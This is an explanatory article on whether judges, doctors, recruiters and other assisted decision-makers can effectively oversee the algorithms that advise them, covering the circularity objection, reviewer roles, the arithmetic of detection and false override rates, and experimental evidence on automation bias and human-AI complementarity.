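# Human Oversight of Algorithms by the People They Assist

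## How assisted decision-makers became overseers

Human oversight of an algorithm means that a person checks what the software produces and has some power to change the result. Courts, welfare agencies, hospitals and employers rely on it mostly for decisions about individual cases. They adopt a decision-support algorithm, which gives a score, prediction or recommendation about a case, and leave the final decision to the judge, caseworker, doctor or recruiter who made it before. That person, the assisted decision-maker, then also has to check the software. Lawmakers rely heavily on this arrangement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard behind every legal regime, from European data-protection law to the Indian judgment on the Aadhaar identity system. Critics object that the people expected to catch the software's errors are the ones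 whose own errors it was brought in to correct.

A judge in New Jersey who must decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail sees the results of the Public Safety Assessment. This tool turns the defendant's age, current charge and record into two scores from one to six, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The scores do not bind the judge, who therefore has two jobs. The first is to use the scores to inform a prediction that judges used to make from the file and their own experience. The second is to check the scores, because at that hearing the judge is the last person who can keep a wrong score from sending someone to jail. These jobs conflict, since the judge has to give the scores weight but also needs a view of the case formed without them to check them against.

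An override is a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. Two rates measure how well a reviewer overrides. The detection rate is the share of the algorithm's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer changes. Both rates are zero for a judge who follows every recommendation and 100 percent for one who reverses them all. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system with too little independent checking, pushes both rates down. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, pushes them up. Institutions hope for complementarity, where person and algorithm together do better than either alone.

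Lawyers and engineers call such a judge a "human in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the term as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision. A person *on* the loop watches the system run and steps in on exceptions. A person *over* the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews its performance in bulk, and so notices harm to any one individual late. The judge at the hearing is also a first-degree overseer, meaning one who takes part in the decision. An auditor who only checks the decision afterwards is a second-degree overseer.

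### The circle, and where it came from

The objection to making the judge the overseer runs in four steps.

1. People who decide cases are inconsistent, and some are biased. Crootof and colleagues cite a study of juvenile court judges who gave higher sentences, on average, in the week after the local university's football team unexpectedly lost.
2. The institution therefore brings in an algorithm to improve on their judgement.
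3. The algorithm also makes mistakes, some of them biased, so the institution wants a person to review its output.
4. The person it picks is the one whose judgement it doubted at the start.

This is the circularity problem, and an institution caught in it has an empty cycle in place of a safeguard.

Bainbridge (1983) made an early version of the argument in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about the operators of industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to get rid of him. But designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, and designers still leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The result is an arbitrary collection of tasks, with little thought given to the person who has to do them.

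One such task is taking over in an emergency. Physical skills decay without use, so a once experienced operator who has been watching an automated process may now be inexperienced. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, as does the operator's picture of its present state. That picture takes time to build, and operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Yet operators usually take over because something is wrong, and they then need more skill than average.

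The other task is monitoring. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

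Bainbridge saw a "more serious irony" in asking an operator to monitor whether an automatic control system is doing its job well, when the system is there because it does the job better than the operator. Where the rules are fully specified, the computer applies them faster, across more dimensions and by more exact criteria, so nobody can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge, at some higher level, whether they look acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement was not adequate, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the two differ. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task". If operators had to monitor the details anyway, the computer would have to use methods and work at a speed they could follow, even if that made it less efficient. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might also need the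 most spending on training.

Judges who use risk scores share only some of the problems of plant operators. An operator watches for a rare event, while a judge must act on each file that arrives. Both face the problem of whose decision should stand, but in one way it is worse for judges. Operators usually find out eventually that a plant is failing, whereas a judge who jails a defendant on a wrong score never learns that the defendant would have come back to court.

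Later writers found the same circular reasoning when they discussed bias. A writer for VentureBeat used the phrase "retrofit human" for the habit of adjusting people to the limits of an AI system when designers should be adjusting the system to people. Using bail as an example, the writer asked "where does this cycle end?" if institutions adopt advisory algorithms because humans are biased, and then hold that algorithmic bias requires human oversight. The writer also criticized the design of such systems, because judges may simply ignore a score if they lack the information to question it and never have to account for rejecting it. An institution could fix that design fault, but the reasoning would still be circular.

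In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, an essay for Slate, the policy researchers Green and Kak (2021) argued that policymakers were asking people to oversee algorithms that had been promoted as making up for human deficiencies. In a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center reproduced, they warned that policymakers should not present even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to algorithmic harms.

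Green (2021) makes the fullest version of the argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 such policies and proposes that agencies justify an algorithm publicly before adopting it. Green argues that people may lack the skills to monitor algorithms, citing Bainbridge, and, separately, that the reasoning behind the policies is "contradictory and circular". Green explains that this reasoning persists because governments and vendors can promote an algorithm as more capable than people, then answer its critics by pointing to the people who oversee it. The writer Cory Doctorow quotes this passage in Pluralistic's *AI's "human in the loop" isn't*.

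For an AI meant to correct human imperfection to work, its human overseer has to be right often enough, and about the cases that matter. Doctorow's own summary, that the overseer must be perfect, is too strong.

### Whether the circle closes

The four steps describe a tension, but they prove that oversight fails only if the weakness that justified the algorithm also makes people bad at overseeing it, and it may not. A judge whose decisions vary from week to week can still know a fact that the score leaves out. Crootof and colleagues give a medical example in which software that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. The physician may well be worse than the software at estimating risk across a thousand patients, but knows that this patient refuses transfusions.

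Institutions also don't always adopt an algorithm because they distrust their staff. Some want speed or lower costs, so the first step of the argument doesn't apply to them. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began garnishing their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit, which Crootof and colleagues report, found that 93 percent of those determinations were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer had taken part. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what review achieved. It still suggests that review did some good, but so many of the reviewed accusations were false that it is hard to call review a safeguard.

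The usual defence of having people oversee the algorithms that assist them is that humans and machines are good at different things. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed machines as better at routine and repetitive work and humans as better at improvising. Engineers came to call this method MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". On this view, an institution can without contradiction doubt a judge's consistency and rely on the judge's grasp of context, because those are different abilities.

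Crootof and colleagues accept that the lists contain some truth, but they call the policy that follows from them the "MABA-MABA trap". Putting a person beside a machine creates a new system with its own failures. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, staff took actions that uncovered the reactor core, but they were responding to mechanical failures and to instruments that showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. A list of the operators' strengths would not have predicted these failures. Crootof and colleagues also count among the failures of hybrid systems the "basic tautological challenge" of having humans monitor systems that exist to outperform them.

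Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on quantifiable data and leave out the rest of a person's life, which is a reason to want a human involved. They also observe that humans often perform badly when reviewing algorithmic output. A reviewer with information the software lacks has a chance to improve on its output, but whether that happens depends on the detection rate, the false override rate, and how often the software is wrong.

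### Consistency against flexibility

Green argues that institutions want contradictory things, and the argument would hold even if reviewers were excellent. Public agencies have long tried to treat like cases alike, which calls for rules, and to take account of individual circumstances, which calls for discretion. An algorithm serves the first aim by making the same recommendation about two equivalent reports of a neglectful parent. The human reviewer is there to serve the second by noticing what is special about one of the families. Every override made for that reason gives up some of the uniformity that justified using the algorithm.

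*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 decision of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, contains the same tension. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, as an aid to individualised sentencing. Judges could rely on some portions of the assessment and reject others, so two judges can follow the decision faithfully and sentence similar defendants differently.

American sentencing went through this change before judges used software. Lawmakers enacted mandatory guidelines to standardise sentences across judges. Crootof and colleagues liken these guidelines to a rudimentary algorithm. The US Supreme Court later gave federal judges back much of their discretion, and they have since felt increasingly free to depart from the guidelines.

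A consistent default with exceptions for facts unavailable to the algorithm would be a sensible mixture of rules and discretion, provided somebody states what counts as an exception. The contradiction arises when a policy promises both uniform treatment and unrestricted judgement. Crootof and colleagues similarly argue that once tailoring to the individual becomes the default, the system loses the fairness of treating like cases alike and much of its efficiency.

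### What review may be for besides accuracy

Legislators often want human reviewers to serve purposes in addition to, or instead of, improving decisions. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* mentions a Washington state law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. It lists public trust and preserving a "human element" among the aims of such rules, along with protection against machine errors. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and one person may fill several.

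| Role | What the person is there to do | Must the person catch errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong outputs, fit sound ones to unusual circumstances, counter bias | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Yes, in a breakdown |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Not necessarily |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | Disputed |
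| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Not necessarily, but needs real power over the result |
| Stand-in | Serve as evidence that someone has done something about automation | No |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | No |
| Interface | Help people use the system and understand its results | No |

The dignitary role is the hardest to assess because its defenders disagree about what it requires. Defenders of the strong version believe that letting a machine decide something important about a person reduces that person to a data record, and that using a human decision-maker shows respect whatever the outcome. The weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, values the human for what he or she does, such as hearing the person's own account or weighing a circumstance the software missed. A reviewer who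 approves everything at a glance might nominally satisfy the strong version, but not the weaker one.

Giving reasons matters most to people who want to contest a decision. A defendant who learns why a judge refused release can answer the reasons or appeal, and the judge can give reasons even without finding fault with the score. But the judge might invent a rationale for a score that nobody in the courtroom can explain. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, so involving a human may make a decision more acceptable without making it sounder.

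The friction role requires the least skill from the reviewer. If regulators required a person to approve each high-frequency trade, the delay would slow trading even if that person were bad at spotting bad trades. The "warm body" role can conflict with accuracy. Keeping doctors in the loop protects their jobs, but patients are worse off if more of them are injured as a result.

Failed review does the most damage to accountability, because someone still gets blamed. Crootof and colleagues would hold the human responsible only if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Laws set similar conditions for meaningful review, though their wording differs. The reviewer must have the information, competence, time and authority to change a result, and must actually use them. Oversight is nominal when it exists on paper but has little or no chance of changing a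 wrong result. A judge who signs off on scores under nominal oversight can still be blamed for a wrongful detention, even though the signature gave the defendant no protection.

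## When a reviewer makes an algorithm's decisions better or worse

A reviewer repairs some of an algorithm's wrong outputs and spoils some of its right ones. Which effect is larger depends partly on how often the algorithm was wrong to begin with. For a decision with two possible answers, such as release or detain, the arithmetic is short. Let *a* be the probability that the algorithm is right, *s* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. The final decision is right if the algorithm was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the algorithm was wrong and the reviewer changed it. Accuracy after review is therefore

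*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*s*.

Without review, accuracy is *a*. Review raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*s*, the share of all cases in which the reviewer corrects an error, is larger than *af*, the share in which the reviewer makes a right answer wrong. Equivalently, *s*/*f* must exceed *a*/(1 − *a*).

A reviewer who catches half of the errors (*s* = 0.5) and wrongly changes one right output in twenty (*f* = 0.05) has an *s*/*f* of 10. If the algorithm is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer improves accuracy only if *s*/*f* exceeds 9, which it just does. In 1,000 cases the reviewer corrects 50 of the 100 wrong outputs and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.905. If the institution then buys an algorithm that is right 97 percent of the time, *s*/*f* must exceed about 32. The same reviewer now corrects 15 errors and spoils 48 or 49 right answers, so accuracy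 falls from 0.97 to 0.9365. A reviewer who still catches half of the errors would need a false override rate below about 1.5 percent to improve on this algorithm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) has warned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes, and the formula shows one reason why.

Equivalently, review raises accuracy when more than half of the overrides are right, because with two possible answers every override either corrects an error or creates one. The reviewer was right in 50 of 95 overrides of the weaker algorithm and in about 15 of 64 overrides of the stronger one.

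The second calculation probably overstates how much the reviewer helps, because it assumes that the detection rate stays the same when the algorithm improves. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested this with commercial face recognition software, where a false positive means the software has matched photographs of two different people. Even untrained reviewers caught some of these errors. But at the strictest setting tested, where the software wrongly matches about one in 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people, their detection rate was less than half the rate at looser settings, probably because the false matches that remain at a strict setting are pairs of people who look alike. If *s* fell from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example above, accuracy after review would be 0.929. Detection rates also varied between algorithms of similar accuracy, so a buyer can't infer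 them from the vendor's accuracy figures.

### Unequal costs and selected cases

So far every mistake has counted the same. Let *M* be the harm done when the reviewer misses an algorithm's error and *W* the harm done by a wrong override. Review is then worthwhile if *s*/*f* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*) multiplied by *W*/*M*. The reviewer who lowered accuracy to 0.9365 is still worth having if a missed error does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a wrong override. A hospital could reasonably accept the lower accuracy when doctors check software that gives patients the all-clear, since a missed error may be a missed cancer and a wrong override an unnecessary second scan. In bail cases the ratio of harms is contested, and the formula can't settle it. When a judge checks a recommendation to detain, a missed error jails someone who would have come back to court, and a wrong override frees someone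 who won't come back.

The relevant *a* is also the algorithm's accuracy on the cases the reviewer sees. Suppose an algorithm is right 97 percent of the time overall but only 80 percent of the time on doubtful cases that the institution can pick out. On those cases the hurdle is 4, and a reviewer with a ratio of 10 improves the decisions considerably. How well an institution can pick out such cases varies a great deal. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents audit patient records, for example to check whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Two of the agents had similar accuracy on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent, but to bring the combined system up to a target of 76 percent, the first needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and the second of 29.6 percent.

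### A reviewer who is less accurate than the algorithm

The circularity problem concerns a reviewer who, deciding alone, would do worse than the algorithm. Suppose this reviewer has accuracy *h*, makes errors independently of the algorithm, and overrides it at every disagreement. The reviewer then catches an error whenever their own answer is right, so *s* = *h*, and spoils a right output whenever their own answer is wrong, so *f* = 1 − *h*. Accuracy after review is exactly *h*. This would be true even if the errors were not independent, because a reviewer who overrides at every disagreement replaces the algorithm's answers with their own. Review therefore helps only if *h* exceeds *a*, and an institution that bought the algorithm because *a* exceeded *h* gets the same accuracy it would have had without it.

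The circularity argument is therefore correct about this kind of reviewer, and the detection rate can hide the loss of accuracy. A reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time, checking an algorithm that is right 90 percent of the time, catches 80 percent of its errors. That would look impressive in an audit, even though accuracy has fallen from 90 percent to 80 percent.

Something close to this happened in an experiment on lie detection. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model with 90 percent accuracy were right only 76 percent of the time. They must have overturned at least 15 percent of the model's right answers, and more if they caught any of its errors. People are generally poor at spotting lies, so one would expect the argument to hold here.

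A reviewer who is a worse forecaster than an algorithm in general can still improve its decisions by mostly leaving it alone and overriding it only when they have relevant information it lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the standard example. A formula might predict quite well whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given evening, but somebody who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. The same applies when a reviewer knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions and the algorithm doesn't take this into account.

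Suppose a reviewer who would be right only 75 percent of the time alone checks an algorithm that is right 90 percent of the time. In 1,000 cases, this reviewer overrides the algorithm 25 times, always because of a fact missing from the software's data, and is right in 20 of them. The detection rate is only 20 percent, but the false override rate is 5 in 900, so *s*/*f* is 36 and accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.915. By contrast, the reviewer who overrode at every disagreement caught 80 percent of the errors but lowered accuracy.

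Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state the broken-leg condition formally. It requires that there be some cases, among both the true yeses and the true noes, in which the person is right and the algorithm wrong. That only guarantees that there is something to correct. Complementarity needs more. If the reviewer never changes an answer that both agree on, it follows from their definitions that two things must hold:

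- Right overrides outnumber wrong ones, or the pair does no better than the algorithm.
- The reviewer gives way to the algorithm rightly more often than wrongly, or the pair does no better than the reviewer.

Researchers can test whether experts know things that a good algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) did so with emergency physicians and a risk score for patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The score was highly competitive with the physicians' own assessments, yet the results supported having experts work with an algorithm even where it easily outperforms them. Such a test can show that physicians used useful knowledge in their decisions, but not that a physician looking at the score would override it at the right moments.

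A reviewer's job is harder when a decision has more than two possible answers. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, point out that common designs expect the human to correct a bad output and don't let them abort the task. The human then has to be as capable as the machine at the task itself, although recognising an error would take less skill. In a yes/no decision, recognising an error is enough to correct it, because if "yes" is wrong, the answer is "no". But a doctor who rightly rejects one of twenty possible diagnoses may still choose another wrong one, so *s* should count only the corrections that end at the right answer.

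### How seeing the output first makes errors overlap

Reviewers can't correct an algorithm's errors if they make the same ones. If a judge reads the file and forms a view before looking at the score, the judge and the score will often be wrong about different defendants. If the judge sees the score first, it influences how the judge reads the file. The judge is then more likely to agree with the score, whether it is right or wrong, so both *s* and *f* fall.

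To measure the room for correction, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions like those that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Groups of three people working without help were right on 62.5 percent of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3 percent. The groups were right and the model wrong on 12.7 percent, and the reverse was true on 15.5 percent. Anyone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0 percent.

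Other raters answered the same questions with help from a model. In one version, they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. On the questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, raters' accuracy was 20.6 percent with this help and 36.7 percent without it. In the other version, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in most of the answers for the rater to edit, and the corresponding figures were 21.8 and 36.2 percent. On questions that the models got right, raters were more accurate with help, by 7.3 points in the first version and 11.5 in the second. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 percent in the first version and 64.5 in the second, so the loss of useful corrections would not be visible from the overall figure alone. The comparison doesn't prove that the help caused this loss, though a loss is what one would expect.

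Following the algorithm more often can make decisions better or worse. If reviewers defer at random, *s* and *f* shrink in the same proportion, and accuracy moves back towards *a*. This helps when the reviewer was doing harm, but it reduces the gain from a reviewer with broken-leg knowledge, because that reviewer had very few false overrides to avoid.

Recent mathematical work reaches similar conclusions about overlap. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) examines methods that combine two parties' answers according to how confident each is. If both parties are 80 percent accurate, such methods can outperform either one alone only when the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. If both are nearly perfect, the correlation has to be close to zero. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the algorithm has to become good enough to help the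 person before it becomes good enough to replace them, and that the window between these points narrows as the two have more knowledge in common. On real forecasting questions, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models don't naturally meet the conditions for complementarity, and that prompting them to err differently from people had little effect.

Some evidence suggests that human reviewers can improve an algorithm's decisions. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of a person and a model were less correlated (0.41) than those of the two models (0.60), so people had more to add than a second model did. Campagner and colleagues found in seven clinical case studies that complementarity can survive automation bias as long as the person's and the algorithm's errors stay different enough. They also describe a "dominance trap", in which an algorithm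 with a large advantage gradually reduces the human corrections that complementarity depends on.

### What an override rate can reveal

Managers and regulators rarely know *s* or *f*, because they rarely know which outputs were wrong. They can easily count overrides, but the override rate, *af* + (1 − *a*)*s*, adds together overrides of correct outputs and overrides of wrong ones, which need to be separated. The table shows four reviewers of an algorithm that is right 97 percent of the time.

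| Reviewer, per 1,000 cases | Errors repaired | Right outputs spoiled | Override rate | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 97.0% |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 3% | 100% |
| Overrides 3% of cases at random | about 1 | about 29 | 3% | 94.2% |
| Catches half the errors, spoils one right output in twenty | 15 | 48 or 49 | 6.4% | 93.65% |

A reviewer who overrides only the algorithm's errors can have the same override rate as one who picks cases at random. If an agency set a minimum rate to prove that its oversight was real, staff could meet it by overriding cases at random without reading the files, and the decisions would be worse than if they had approved everything. A very low rate is more informative if there is an independent estimate of the algorithm's accuracy. If reviewers override one case in 1,000 and the algorithm gets 30 in 1,000 wrong, they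 can't be catching more than one error in 30. Without that estimate, a low rate might mean that the algorithm makes few errors.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, a branch of psychology that considers separately how well people can tell a signal from noise and how ready they are to report one. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this idea to ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrest. They found that people's apparent vigilance was mostly a general reluctance to change their minds. People kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when it was right and the AI's was wrong, but also 66 percent of the time when it was wrong and the AI's was right.

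The AI in these datasets was right 77 percent of the time. Its advice correctly contradicted the person in 21 percent of cases and incorrectly in 13 percent. Based on these averages, people wrongly rejected the AI's answer in an estimated 14 percent of all cases and rightly rejected it in about 10 percent, which would make them three or four percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. The estimate is rough because it pools very different tasks, and on some of them people with advice were more accurate than the AI.

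### The experiments taken together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest hand-collected body of evidence on complementarity. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. To compare tasks scored in different ways, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples.

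The human-AI combinations beat people working alone by a fair margin (*g* = 0.64), but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the outcomes measured, it would therefore have been better on average to use only the stronger of the two.

Results varied widely around this average. When people chose between set options, as they do in most oversight, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). It did better when people created something, such as text or images (*g* = 0.19), though with only 34 results that gain could be due to chance. Who was stronger alone mattered most. The combination outperformed both when the humans were stronger (*g* = 0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54). Humans made the final decision in more than 95 percent of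 the systems.

Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The formula supports this. The AI's accuracy, and therefore the hurdle, was the same in both tasks, so the difference had to come from the reviewers. To reach 90 percent on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors.

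These results cover mostly older AI. The same three researchers have since built a self-updating version of the analysis, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first set. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 results that included the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, but most oversight doesn't divide the work this way. The researchers did only small checks of the agents' work, but finding the shortfall again in these newer studies makes it hard to attribute the original finding to outdated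 software.

Neither analysis is much of a guide to any particular court or hospital, because results varied enormously between experiments and the experiments covered only tasks that researchers chose to study. Average accuracy also doesn't reflect that some errors are more serious than others, as discussed above. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

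A more pointed criticism is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials with no practice, and only ten papers included conditions in which participants found out whether they had been right. Where people got explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the human–AI combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). Where they got both, it tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though that estimate comes from 24 results and its margin of error includes zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the difference might have other causes.

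If the critics are right, the published averages understate how well reviewers do when they soon learn how a case turned out. Judges deciding bail get no such feedback on the defendants they jail, so the experiments without feedback may be the better guide to bail decisions.

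## Why reviewers miss the algorithm's errors

Suppose a screening mammogram shows a cancer, but the software has already suggested to the radiologist that the breast is healthy. To correct the software, the radiologist has to accept that the suggestion could be wrong, give the image enough attention, find the signs of cancer and believe them over the suggestion. Reviewers can fail at any of these steps, and some causes of failure get stronger as the algorithm improves.

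### When the output arrives

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem that the automated aid failed to report, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour because the software left it unmarked. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it, such as ordering a biopsy because the software marked healthy tissue. *Automation Bias*, an online reference page that takes its definition from a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, attributes omission errors to people assuming that nothing is wrong when the aid gives no alert.

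The psychologist Skitka measured both kinds in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them which button to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

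Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The students estimated that the aid announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. They underrated it and still didn't check, so too much faith in the aid doesn't explain why they didn't. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick) describes such an aid as a shortcut that people use in place of vigilance.

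The aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But its instructions were right on 88 events, so anyone who always followed them would have done almost as well. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve errors, but responded incorrectly to about five of the events on which it was right.

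### How much attention the case gets

Checking takes time, and the more accurate the algorithm is, the less a reviewer gains from checking it. A careful check of 100 outputs can turn up 25 errors if the algorithm is right 75 percent of the time, but only three if it is right 97 percent of the time. A reviewer with a long queue might reasonably decide that finding three errors isn't worth the time, even though the people affected would probably want those errors caught.

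Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* formally models this choice. A recruiter sees an algorithm's signal about a job candidate and can either act on it or investigate. Investigating always reveals the right answer but subtracts *C* from the recruiter's payoff, while a right decision adds 1. The recruiter investigates only if the estimated probability that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

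Suppose *C* is 0.1, so investigating is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 10 points. If the signal leaves the recruiter 85 percent sure, investigating adds 15 points, so the recruiter investigates and gets the decision right. If a better algorithm leaves the recruiter 95 percent sure, investigating would add only five points, so the recruiter skips it and is wrong one time in twenty. The better algorithm leads to worse decisions, even though the recruiter acts sensibly in both cases given the effort checking takes.

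In the model, the accuracy of recruiters' decisions falls and then rises as the algorithm improves. Decisions are always right when the algorithm is useless, because the recruiter always investigates, and when it is perfect, because there are no errors to find. The model also implies that recruiters who underrate the algorithm decide better, since they check more. That result assumes that investigating always reveals the truth. In practice, a recruiter can investigate and still replace a right answer with a wrong one.

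To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' mathematics. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no algorithm, one that was right about 75 percent of the time, one that was right about 85 percent of the time, or a "perfect" one that was always right. The instructions stated the algorithm's accuracy. Recruiters judged four applications alone and, if they had an algorithm, eight more with it, learning after each whether they had been right. The main analysis covers the remaining 32, which came without feedback, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table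 adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages of the group without an algorithm.

| Algorithm | Accuracy of the algorithm alone | Recruiters' time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| "Bad" | about 75% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| "Good" | about 85% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| "Perfect" | over 99% | 19 seconds | 85% |

The review times support the idea that recruiters put in less effort when the algorithm is better. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, though they didn't reliably open more of the candidate's details. There is much less evidence that the weaker algorithm led to better decisions. The difference between 75 and 74 percent could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The weaker algorithm had a larger lead only on a ten-point scale that also accounted for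 recruiters' confidence, and that result was borderline (*p* of 0.05 or 0.06). The benefit of the weaker algorithm came mostly from experienced recruiters.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* that exaggerates the result of Dell'Acqua's experiment. The passage says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's results they did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

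"Asleep at the wheel" is also an odd description of the recruiters with the better algorithm. If they had copied every recommendation, they would have been right about 85 percent of the time. They were right 74 percent of the time, so they must have overturned at least one in eight of the algorithm's correct recommendations. They seem to have spent little time on each candidate and overridden the algorithm anyway. An employer who cared only about accuracy would have done best to use the better algorithm without the recruiters.

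Effort also affects what reviewers do after they notice an error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and those with a favourable view of AI were also less likely to make corrections.

### When the reviewer stops looking

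A radiologist who does study the image still has to decide when to stop. Experiments on visual search suggest that people are more likely to miss a target when prevalence, the share of images that contain one, is low. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied prevalence in a laboratory study in 2005 and found that miss rates were much higher when targets were rare. Reviewing the research since then, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that lowering prevalence alone has raised miss rates from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent and more.

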